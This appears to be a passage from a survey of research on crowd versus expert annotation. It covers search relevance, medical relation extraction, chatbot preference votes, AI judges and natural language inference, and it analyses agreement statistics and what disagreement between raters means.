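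Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected five lay judgments on each of 4,991 pages from the 2014 competition and had the raters quote supporting passages. The lay majority matched the official label on 79.9% of the pages, which gives a kappa of about 0.60. We estimate from the published vote breakdown that two lay raters agreed with each other on about 69% of pages, and that a lay rater agreed with the assessor on about 73%.

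Unanimous lay votes matched the official label about 95% of the time, four-to-one votes 80%, and three-to-two votes 63%. A close vote was therefore a useful warning that the assessor might disagree, although all five lay raters contradicted her on about 100 pages.

In many of these conflicts, the assessor may have been wrong. Two of the researchers re-examined 200 pages on which the lay majority and the assessor disagreed. They first judged each page without seeing the other labels, then compared notes and agreed on a verdict. They sided with the assessor on 51.5% of the pages and with the crowd on the rest. They attributed 21.5% of the 200 official labels to plain error and another 20% to subjective differences, mostly over how much relevant material a page needs. For one query, the assessor had not accepted home or herbal remedies as "folk remedies" for a sore throat, and the researchers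 sided with the crowd on eight of the nine pages they checked.

The lay raters made more mistakes than the assessors. The researchers classed 37% of the lay raters' 1,000 judgments on these pages as errors. Most of these came from misunderstanding the query or overlooking a relevant passage. For example, when the query asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, one worker accepted a page that only described the disease. The researchers thought that only 16 of the 200 pages required expert knowledge, such as familiarity with the American Revolution. On those 16, they classed 45% of the lay judgments and two of the official labels as errors. Missing knowledge mattered, but it explained few of the disagreements in ordinary web search.

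Changing the order of the work helped more widely, and it requires no new hires. In a test on 370 pages, the lay workers' majority label matched the official label 67.3% of the time when workers switched between queries, and 78.1% of the time when they finished one query before starting the next.

The remaining disagreements had little effect on the search engine rankings that the judgments were meant to produce. On a measure where 1 means an identical order, a ranking based on the lay judgments scored 0.937 against the full official ranking, while one based on official judgments of the same sample of pages scored 0.905. When Kutlu and colleagues replaced the crowd's disagreements with random errors at the same rate, agreement with the sample's own official ranking fell from 0.947 to 0.882, so laypeople seem to have differed from the assessors mostly on pages that had little effect on the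 rankings. The crowd's preference for literal translations, by contrast, changed which systems ranked highest.

### Disagreement as information

Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, argue that an expert label can lose information that a divided crowd preserves. They tested an earlier version of the CrowdTruth method on 975 sentences from medical abstracts. Raters decided how each sentence related two marked terms, such as a drug and a disease. Each sentence was judged by fifteen lay workers, for $0.66 in total, and by one expert, for about $2. The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken the American licensing exam.

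Workers could choose several relations, such as "treats", "causes" or "is a symptom of". CrowdTruth scores a relation by dividing its vote count by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for all relations. One sentence about kidney failure and bone disease received ten votes for "cause", two for "symptom" and one each for three others, so its score for "cause" is 10 / √(100 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.97. The score falls as more votes go to other relations.

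Dumitrache and colleagues then scored both groups against a final set of labels, using F1, a measure that penalizes both false positives and missed cases and equals 1 for perfect work. On causes, the crowd scored 0.907 and the students 0.844. On treatments, the crowd scored 0.966 and the students 0.912. Only the difference on treatments was statistically significant. The design of the comparison also favored the crowd. It compared fifteen crowd workers with one student, used the cut-off at which the crowd did best, and relied on the researchers who had devised CrowdTruth to decide who was right when the two disagreed.

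Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues used the same sentences in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) and had a single author settle each conflict. This time the crowd scored 0.908 and the students 0.895, with no significant difference. A simple majority vote scored 0.847, so the crowd matched the students only when the scoring gave weight to minority votes.

The task was to judge what each sentence stated, and the two groups made different mistakes. Students tended to find relations in a sentence because they knew them to be true. When a sentence said only that someone "was the first to describe the relation" between hemophilia and a joint disease, the student marked it as stating that one causes the other. Lay workers were more likely to notice that a sentence mentioned treatment but miss that the treatment involved terms other than the pair they were judging. Given "Influenza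 treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics are sometimes recommended", some of them marked antivirals as treating antibiotics.

The best evidence that an expert label loses information comes from 47 cases that the researchers could not settle. Most of these sentences hinted at a link between the terms without making clear what it was, yet the students had given each a firm yes or no. Fifteen crowd votes can show vagueness that a single label leaves out. In practice, training a program on the crowd's graded scores helped only slightly. It found causes with an F1 of 0.642, against 0.638 for one trained on the students' labels, and the difference on treatments was not significant.

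A split crowd might also mean that the workers did not understand the medicine. To rule this out, the researchers would need to know whether experts disagree about the same sentences, but only one student labeled each sentence. Dumitrache and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which two experts labeled each item. The crowd's disagreement was consistent with the experts' in that study, but the study covered only 90 sentences.

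### What a single expert label cannot show

Suppose lay raters have split over 100 items and a researcher pays one expert to label them all. Every other expert might have given the same labels, or they might have done so on only 60 items and divided evenly on the other 40. The resolvable share is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second, but the researcher can't tell which case applies from one expert's labels.

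A second expert reveals some of the difference. If experts all agree on a share *r* of the items and divide evenly between two labels on the rest, two independent experts will agree on a share

*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*) / 2

because they agree by luck on half of the divided items. If they agree on 80 of the 100 items, *r* is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A researcher who took the 80% at face value would overestimate the resolvable share.

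Adding experts makes chance agreement less likely. If expert opinion on an item is evenly divided, two experts will agree half the time, three will all agree a quarter of the time, and five will all agree one time in sixteen. Uneven splits are harder to detect. If 80% of experts favor one label, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time. Careless mistakes by experts can cause the opposite error by making a resolvable item look divided.

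The table shows how many labels each study collected.

| Study | Items | Lay labels per item | Who counted as an expert | Expert labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues, emotions | 100 headlines | 10 | The data set's original expert raters | 6 |
| Elazar and colleagues | 76 sentence pairs | 3 | The researchers | Several, on a subset |
| GPQA | 448 questions | Several | People with or pursuing a doctorate in the field | 2 |
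| Freitag and colleagues | 3,418 segments, ten versions each | 1 | Professional translators | 3 per method |
| Kutlu and colleagues | 4,991 web pages | 5 | An official assessor | 1 |
| Dumitrache and colleagues | 975 medical sentences | 15 | A third-year medical student | 1 |

The search and medical studies have the single-expert flaw. Kutlu and colleagues partly make up for it by re-judging 200 pages, but they chose pages where the crowd and the assessor already disagreed, and they counted the two judges' reconciled verdicts. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend asking several experts about each sentence. Asking several is not enough if the project keeps only their joint answer. The 2018 CrowdTruth study also used news sentences that five linguists had labeled, but only their consensus labels were available, so readers can't tell where the linguists differed.

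The translation study has the reverse problem. It has three professional ratings for each translation but only one from the crowd, so it can show where professionals disagree but not where laypeople do.

Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, avoid both problems. They asked ten lay workers about each of many statements linking things to properties, such as leopards to yellow. The three researchers then labeled 154 of the statements themselves, as the experts, choosing some with high, some with medium and some with low agreement among the workers. Working separately, they reached an average kappa of only 0.51. Discussion raised it to 0.72 but left 23 of the statements, or 15%, without an agreed answer.

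The researchers also predicted where lay workers would have good reasons to disagree. They all expected disagreement on 57 of the statements, but agreed among themselves on an answer for 34 of those. Their authority over the answers is limited, because Sommerauer and colleagues wanted to know how people in general see things, and linguists have no special expertise on whether, for example, a leopard is yellow.

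## Crowds and experts choosing between AI answers

AI developers often ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, then use the votes to train or rank models. The preferred answer may be more accurate, or just shorter or better organized. An expert in the subject is better at judging accuracy, but not obviously better at judging length or layout.

### Expert checks of public votes

Chatbot Arena is a free website, running since April 2023, where visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students at Berkeley to serve as experts and judge 160 comparisons that visitors had already voted on, each between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with tools such as search engines and spent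 three to five minutes on each comparison.

When the opponent was Llama 2, two students agreed with each other on 89.8% of the contests and with the visitors on 72.8% and 77.8%. When it was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the students agreed with each other on 79.4% and with the visitors on 73.8% and 83.1%, so one student agreed with the visitors more often than with the other student. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between students to questions that have no right answer, and most of the remaining disagreement between students and visitors to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

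Differences in effort may explain part of that gap. A visitor without graduate training might have caught the same errors by spending five minutes with a search engine. Visitors also had an advantage, since they had written the questions and knew what they wanted from the answers.

Later projects found similar levels of agreement. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, three doctoral students judged 100 contests. Excluding ties, they agreed with one another 77% of the time and with the users 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. Including ties, the figures fell to 59% and 56%. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compares chatbots that can search the web, three experts agreed with users 68% of the time on a sample of 100, again excluding ties.

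But each contest on these sites has only one public vote, so nobody can tell which contests would have divided a crowd.

### Two crowdworkers and two experts

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring answer A to strongly preferring answer B, with a tie in the middle. Miranda and colleagues used the data to train a program that decides whether a comparison should go to a person or an AI judge.

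*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes the second group as "screened domain experts". Expertise in physics should help with one MultiPref prompt, which asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Another prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers to that prompt differed mainly in length (356 words and 53), and it is hard to say what expertise would help someone choose between them.

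Jha compared the two groups and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. Miranda and colleagues had assumed that annotators within a group do not vary, and left the question of whether they do for later research. Jha, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author and plans to release the code once a venue accepts the paper, so someone else still needs to check the results.

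### Two votes and no majority

When two experts disagree, neither answer has a majority, so a researcher who wants a single expert label needs a rule for breaking ties. Suppose both experts prefer answer B, while two crowdworkers split between A and B. Breaking the tie in favor of A makes the crowd's label contradict the experts' label, even though one crowdworker agreed with the experts, while breaking it in favor of B makes the two labels match.

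Jha tried several rules for labeling split pairs. In the table, "A, B, tie" means a split pair gets whichever of its two labels comes first in that order.

| How Jha handled split pairs | Expert and crowd labels differ | They name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
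| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave out all splits | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

The same votes produce opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule used. Rules that favor A produce more conflict partly because the labels favor B by 1.78 to 1. Jha therefore relies on the last row, which covers the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. These comparisons make up 27.6% of the dataset, and Jha expects them to be easier than the rest.

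Two pairs of raters drawn from the same population would sometimes pick opposite winners by chance, so a 9.2% rate of opposite winners does not prove that experts and laypeople judge differently. For example, if 80% of all possible raters prefer B and 20% prefer A, a random pair will agree on B 64% of the time and on A 4% of the time. Two such pairs will both be unanimous 46% of the time (0.68²) and will pick opposite answers 5% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04). So when both pairs are unanimous, they will pick opposite winners about 11% of the time by chance. Jha gives no baseline for chance disagreement, such as a comparison between two pairs of crowdworkers.

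Jha also analyzed MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has no lay raters. Its two groups of raters were the benchmark's authors and a panel of 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the authors counted as experts. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose different labels 30.5% of the time and opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

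The two groups seem to have hardly differed in Zheng and colleagues' own data. On the first part of each question, counting ties, an author and a panelist agreed 65% of the time, and two panelists agreed 63%. Two authors agreed 69% of the time, but on only 49 pairs of votes. Ordinary variation between individuals can therefore produce a difference of 30.5% between the groups.

### When the crowd splits

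None of these figures shows how often experts agree on the comparisons that divide laypeople, but Jha's results contain enough information to work it out. Let *c* be the share of all comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agree. The two experts agree on 49.9%. Both pairs agree internally on 27.6%, so the experts agree while the crowd splits on the remaining 22.3%. The crowd splits on a share 1 − *c*, which gives:

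P(experts agree | crowd splits) = (0.499 − 0.276) / (1 − *c*)

Jha does not report *c*, which could be anywhere from 27.6% to 77.7%, so the answer could be anywhere from 31% to 100%. Two rows of the table narrow this down.

If every split counts as a tie, expert and crowd labels differ on 41.2% of comparisons. These include the 6.5% of comparisons (0.276 × 23.6%) on which both pairs were unanimous but gave different labels. On the other 34.7%, one pair split and the other agreed on a winner.

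The rule "A, B, tie" accounts for the rest. A split pair always contains at least one vote for A or B, so this rule never labels a split as a tie. One group's label is a tie and the other's is a winner on 15.1% of comparisons (44.9% − 29.8%). Of these 15.1 percentage points, 4.0 come from cases where both pairs were unanimous (0.276 × (23.6% − 9.2%)), and the other 11.1 come from cases where one pair split and the other agreed on a tie.

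Exactly one pair therefore split on 45.8% of comparisons (34.7% + 11.1%). In 22.3% of comparisons, the experts agreed and the crowdworkers split, so in the other 23.5% the crowdworkers agreed and the experts split. Adding the 27.6% where both pairs agreed to this 23.5% gives a *c* of about 51.1%. The table shows these shares as approximate numbers of comparisons.

| | Experts agree | Experts split | Total |
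|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees | 2,885 | 2,460 | 5,340 |
| Crowd splits | 2,340 | 2,780 | 5,120 |

The experts agreed about 46% of the time when the crowd split and about 54% of the time when it agreed. The relationship is therefore weak. If *c* had been 55%, both figures would have been about 50%, and knowing that the crowd had split would not have helped predict whether the experts agreed. Rounding in Jha's figures could change the 46% by less than one point, though the calculation assumes that Jha defined agreement in the same way throughout. Another researcher could check the result directly, because MultiPref records which annotator gave each vote, as *RE-PO* (2025) notes.

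The experts also agreed with each other no more often than the crowdworkers did (49.9% against 51.1%). By contrast, training nearly doubled the score on the hard science questions in GPQA. The result is less surprising given that Zhang and colleagues traced far more of MultiPref's disputes to length than to errors.

Even the 46% overstates how much the experts settled, because two people can agree by luck. The earlier formula for two labels, *r* = 2*a* − 1, gives a resolvable share of −9%, which is impossible. Raters here had three options, so two experts who chose at random would agree a third of the time, and the formula becomes:

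*r* = (0.456 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.18

By this estimate, experts reliably agree on about 18% of the contested comparisons. The true figure could be lower, because the lean toward B makes agreement by chance more common. It could also be higher if many expert votes were careless mistakes that made settled questions look open.

In about a quarter of all the comparisons where only one pair agreed, that pair judged the two answers to be tied. A tie may be a useful verdict, but it does not identify a mistake that the crowd missed.

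The 46% is an average over every kind of prompt, from quantum physics to necklaces. Experts may agree far more often about a drug dose than about a gift, and a developer who sent every contested comparison to an expert would pay for judgments on both kinds of question.

### Stable rankings, unstable labels

Individual disagreements matter less to someone who only wants to rank models. Jha ranked the six MultiPref models once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, and the order was the same. The six MT-Bench models also kept their order. Switching between groups changed the MultiPref models' win rates only slightly, from a 2.1-point drop to a 2.8-point rise, because most individual reversals cancelled out.

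A ranking can also stay the same because its models are far apart. The gaps between neighboring models in MultiPref ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points, and Jha estimates that the closest two had a 38% chance of swapping places. If ten models were spread evenly between the same top and bottom scores, neighbors would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighboring pair would have roughly a 20% chance of swapping. With nine pairs, the chance of at least one swap is about 1 − 0.805⁹, or 86%. For twenty models, Jha estimates that it is above 99.9%.

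Jha supports this method by pointing out that it gives a 28% chance of a swap for six evenly spaced models, the same as resampling the real data. But the real models are not evenly spaced, and the same calculation with their actual gaps gives about 61%. The match therefore looks like a coincidence, and the method may overstate how easily rankings change. Ten models packed into the same range would still be more likely to change order than six, but the 86% figure is only a rough guide.

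Averaging also doesn't protect anyone who uses the labels one at a time. A developer who trains a model on individual preferences, or tests an AI judge against them, relies on the label given to each comparison.

### Which humans an AI judge agrees with

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges to choose between answers, and they often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three openly available models, two from Qwen and one from Google, on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the table covers the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

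| AI judge | Agrees with expert label | Agrees with crowd label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. When Jha included every comparison, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the confidence intervals for two judges reached zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many comparisons had also been inconclusive.

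Jha first suspected that random errors by the judges were hiding the true size of the lean. If so, the more consistent judges should have leaned more, but they leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possibility is that the models learned lay preferences from training on crowd votes, but Jha could not test this without access to their training data.

Small changes in procedure affected the verdicts more than the choice of human group did. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only a judge's required reply format, the judge gave the same verdict as before on just 47.2% of 500 items.

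AI judges don't always agree more with laypeople than with experts, either. In Chiang and colleagues' check of Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the site's visitors on 75.6% of contests against each opponent, and with the graduate students on 76.3% to 81.0%. The differences are small and come from only 160 contests, but they are in the opposite direction from Jha's. The students had looked up facts before voting, which may have brought their votes closer to GPT-4's on questions with a right answer.

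AI judges can have trouble matching experts when the question is about quality rather than fact. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers, who compared research proposals without knowing which system had written them. Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' preferences on overall quality with 59.5% to 72.6% accuracy. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%.

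The fact that an AI judge picks a winner is also weak evidence that people would agree on one. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on the MultiPref dataset, and it picked a winner in 73.1% of the comparisons where people clearly agreed and 73.8% of those where they were divided.

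## Language inference judgments that stay divided

In natural language inference, raters read a premise, take it as true, and judge whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Snow and colleagues' sentence pairs and the sentences with a missing action were both tests of this kind. For some items, researchers have collected 100 or more labels from non-experts, enough to see whether disagreement fades as the number of raters grows.

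In one premise, a speaker complains that a place, probably a stadium, isn't large enough, and recalls about 40,000 people squeezing into it. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of five raters chose entailment and two chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) explain in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* that the complaint supports entailment, but 40,000 is a lot of people in one place.

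Researchers also disagree about what entailment means. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Most inference datasets use a looser definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes an early dispute over this. Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about how much world knowledge readers could use. Manning wanted a task that felt natural to untrained people, and dataset builders have mostly followed him.

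The definition affects who counts as an expert. A semanticist, a linguist who studies meaning, is an authority on strict entailment. Under the everyday definition, ordinary readers set the standard, and a semanticist can only predict what they will infer.

### One cluster of opinion or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether disagreements like the one about the stadium are just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers moved a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), with 0 for a hypothesis that could be true but need not be. The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings agreed unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had rated too few pairs. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings so that a habit of pushing the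 slider to the ends would not look like disagreement.

If each pair has one true answer and raters miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve, which would be wider for harder pairs. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability.

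For most pairs, extra curves did not help. But in 20% of pairs a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the models with several curves generally predicted the unseen ratings better. Few pairs needed a third curve. In one divided pair, raters disagreed over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

The 20% may be a little high, because ratings that pile up at one end of the slider form a lopsided distribution that two bell curves can fit better than one. A second cluster also doesn't prove that both answers are reasonable, because raters who lack a fact can form their own cluster.

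Pavlick and Kwiatkowski separately tested whether missing context caused the disagreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a related word. Raters saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the hypothesis. The average variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The benefit of allowing several curves rather than one rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, and was about the same for paragraphs, at 0.22.

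For example, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not imply "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that boating ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group left the question open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that longer texts are more tiring to judge. Fatigue could explain the wider spread, but it less easily explains the separate clusters. The test shows that general context doesn't reliably reduce disagreement. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a specific missing fact, such as the diagnosis in the methotrexate case.

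### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and named the resulting dataset ChaosNLI. Most of the items came from SNLI, which uses image captions, and MNLI, which covers many kinds of writing. From these two datasets, they chose only items on which exactly three of the five original raters had agreed. The remaining items, which they did not select for disagreement, ask which of two events better explains how a short story gets from its beginning to its end.

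Nie and colleagues tried to exclude careless raters. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy inference items. Roughly one in ten later items was a hidden check with a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these.

| Source | Items | Original labels per item | New majority differs from original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
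| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |
| Story explanations | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |

The overturned labels make up 3.8% of the SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one, each of which has about 10,000 items.

Two SNLI items show why five votes are too few. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. In the other, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The original raters voted three to two for entailment on both. With 100 new labels from lay raters, the headphones item was settled at 93 to 7 for neutral, while the parachute item split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

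The remaining splits recurred when different people voted. For 200 items from each source, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from a new group of people. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The vote shares were also close, with a distance of 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI, where 0 means identical shares. Assuming an equal three-way split for every item would have given distances of 0.38 and 0.30.

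### Ten reasons for a split

Jiang and de Marneffe studied 450 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI, plus 60 on which no label had received more than two of the five original votes. They identified ten reasons for disagreement, in three classes: uncertain meaning, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits. Two annotators with graduate training in linguistics independently assigned reasons to 110 of the items. Their agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

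For each reason, the table gives the number of the 450 items that had it and the share of those items on which at least 80 of the 100 lay raters still agreed. Some items had more than one reason. The last column is an inference from the descriptions of the reasons, and Jiang and de Marneffe did not test it. "Strict" refers to the logician's definition of entailment.

| Reason | Example | Items | At least 80 agreed | Could training in semantics settle the label? |
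|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely but unstated inference | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd. Does he think it's absurd? | 165 | 13% | Only if the task is strict |
| Word meaning | Do "technological advances" include advances in electronics? | 124 | 18% | Sometimes; it can identify the senses but not always choose one |
| Unclear reference | Do two mentions of a prime minister mean the same man? | 75 | 15% | No, the guidelines must say |
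| Small added detail | The hypothesis adds "said the report" | 51 | 25% | Only if the task is strict |
| Implicature | One village sells "some of the most authentic" papyrus. Is it the only seller? | 24 | 13% | Only if the task is strict |
| Typos and fragments | The whole premise is "profit rather" | 22 | 23% | No, the missing text is needed |
| Question as hypothesis | "Do you have any children?" | 15 | 20% | Partly |
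| Presupposition | "What changed?" and then "Nothing changed." | 12 | 0% | Only with a rule about what questions take for granted |
| Unclear time | Is the hypothesis about the time before or after a product's release? | 12 | 25% | No, the guidelines must say |
| Shared wording | A claim "sounds convincing" when townsfolk say it. Do they find it convincing? | 8 | 0% | Usually |

Under a strict definition, a semanticist could settle most items that involve an unstated inference, an added detail, an implicature or misleading shared wording. Those four reasons account for 248 of the 508 in the table, or about half. Under the everyday definition, her training would help much less, because whether a nod makes agreement "most likely" is a judgment about people.

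A strict panel could also agree unanimously on an answer that almost every lay reader rejects. For the item with "said the report", 97 of the 100 lay raters chose entailment, although the premise mentions no report. A panel that unanimously rejected entailment would be applying a rule the lay raters had not been given, rather than drawing on knowledge about the sentence that the raters lacked.

In semantic theory, one question entails another if every answer to the first also answers the second. However, Jiang and de Marneffe point out that no definition separates neutral pairs of questions from contradictory ones. *From Disagreement to Understanding* treats problems with questions, reference and time as gaps in the instructions that clearer guidelines can usually fix.

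A split can also hide how individual raters see an item. For the item about the nod, 63 raters chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that each rater may think Sir James probably agrees, with some labeling "probably" as entailment and others as neutral. In other splits, raters read the item differently and are sure of their answers, like the doctors who contradict one another. Having raters answer on a slider should distinguish these cases, since shared doubt would produce one cluster of ratings and different readings would produce two.

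### Agreement that hides a second reading

Raters sometimes agree on an item that has another reasonable reading. Of the 100 lay raters, 82 accepted that a claim about technological advances covers electronics, although other kinds of technology exist.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), raters had to explain their labels. In one item, the premise is that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original MNLI raters had all chosen neutral. The new raters' labels were 73% neutral, 23% entailment and 4% contradiction. One rater who chose entailment reasoned that museums usually attract many visitors.

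An earlier account of the project, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), describes 12 unanimous items that the researchers had planned to use to catch inattentive raters. They found that raters gave legitimate reasons for different labels on these items too. Asking for reasons may have led people to look for less obvious readings, but the items had also originally been judged unanimous on only five votes each. In a pilot for ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items with unanimous original votes. The labels still varied, though less than for the contested SNLI items (average entropy 0.31 against 0.80).

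### Labels that annotators withdraw

A lasting split may still contain mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from defensible differences by having annotators check their own work. Four annotators, three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, labeled 500 items drawn at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

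A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approves their own reason the second time. In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives a price in cents, but later rejected that reason. "Contradiction" therefore counts as an error here, even though two other annotators accepted the reason. The rule also misses any mistake that an annotator approves the second time.

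Weber-Genzel and colleagues call this first check self-validation. A separate check, peer-validation, keeps a label and its reason if at least two of the other three annotators accept them, even if the annotator who wrote them no longer does.

| | Before checking | After self-validation | After peer-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, added up over the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
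| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

On second judgment, the annotators found that 129 of their own 878 labels, about 15%, were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors on 188 items. Since 129 labels can't belong to 188 items, the larger number probably counts every item where an annotator rejected at least one of their own reasons.

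Some of the errors came from missing knowledge. One annotator chose contradiction because they thought "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy, and later rejected that reason. Checking a dictionary could have prevented this error.

But many items kept more than one label. Each item can have at most three labels, so 749 labels on 500 items mean that at least 125 items kept two or more. After peer-validation, at least 71 still did. One of these has the premise "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head" and the hypothesis that Tommy hurt his own head. Three of the four annotators accepted reasons for both entailment and neutral, since the head could be Tommy's or another man's. They agreed that the sentence was ambiguous, and a few more lines of the story would probably have shown whose head it was.

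Agreement rose partly because removing rejected labels removes disagreement. The annotators had also read one another's reasons by then, which may have changed their minds. Four other annotators might have split differently. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that these four used the three labels in different proportions and "are not interchangeable".

Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that a few highly trained annotators can detect errors more reliably than a large crowd. They ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspect in several ways and counted the errors among the top 100. Ranking by how often the other annotators had approved a label's reasons found 47 errors, ranking by how many of the four annotators had chosen the label found 42, and ranking by the 100 crowd votes found 35. A random order would find about 15.

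The comparison favors the trained annotators. A label counts as an error only if every annotator who gave it fails to approve their own reason for it, so a label that several of them chose is unlikely to be counted as an error. The annotators also judged written reasons, while the crowd had only voted.

### Looking for ambiguity first

*From Disagreement to Understanding*, a 2025 position paper, proposes that systems check a sentence pair for ambiguity before judging the inference. If a system found any, it would identify the type, write a separate version for each reading, and judge each version separately. For the Tommy item, one version would say that the picture hit Tommy's own head, and the other that it hit someone else's.

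The paper argues that ambiguity in the text is a more reliable sign of real differences in interpretation than disagreement caused by poor instructions or annotators' habits. That is plausible for the Tommy item. But the paper also counts likely but unstated inferences as ambiguity, and these were the most common reason for disagreement in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample. Rewording the sentence about Sir James's nod would not resolve the disagreement unless the new version stated his opinion, which nobody knows.

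Someone also has to decide which sentences are ambiguous, and even the two trained linguists sometimes disagreed about why an item would divide people. The paper reports no experiments and notes that researchers still lack inference datasets labeled by type of ambiguity.

### Would experts also disagree?

Nie and colleagues' results support the claim that agreement on an item is stable among the kind of people they recruited. This is narrower than their description of the level of human agreement as "an intrinsic property of a data point". Both groups of 100 were lay raters, and they might also split in the same way over the methotrexate answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's clusters have the same limitation.

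Fluent readers already know most of what they need to judge language inference, as with Snow and colleagues' tasks, so experts probably have less to add than they would on a question about a drug dose. The items that kept several labels in VariErr also suggest this. However, those annotators were mostly students, and each could give an item several labels, so an item could have two labels without two people disagreeing.

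Other labels from trained annotators don't show whether experts would settle these disputes either. Jiang and de Marneffe's linguists labeled the reasons for disagreement, not the inferences themselves. RTE2, one of the datasets Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used, has inference labels from researchers in the field, but only one published label per pair. The majority label from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's new crowd matched the published label on 69% of 100 pairs, about the same as the 71% for MNLI, whose original labels came from crowdworkers.

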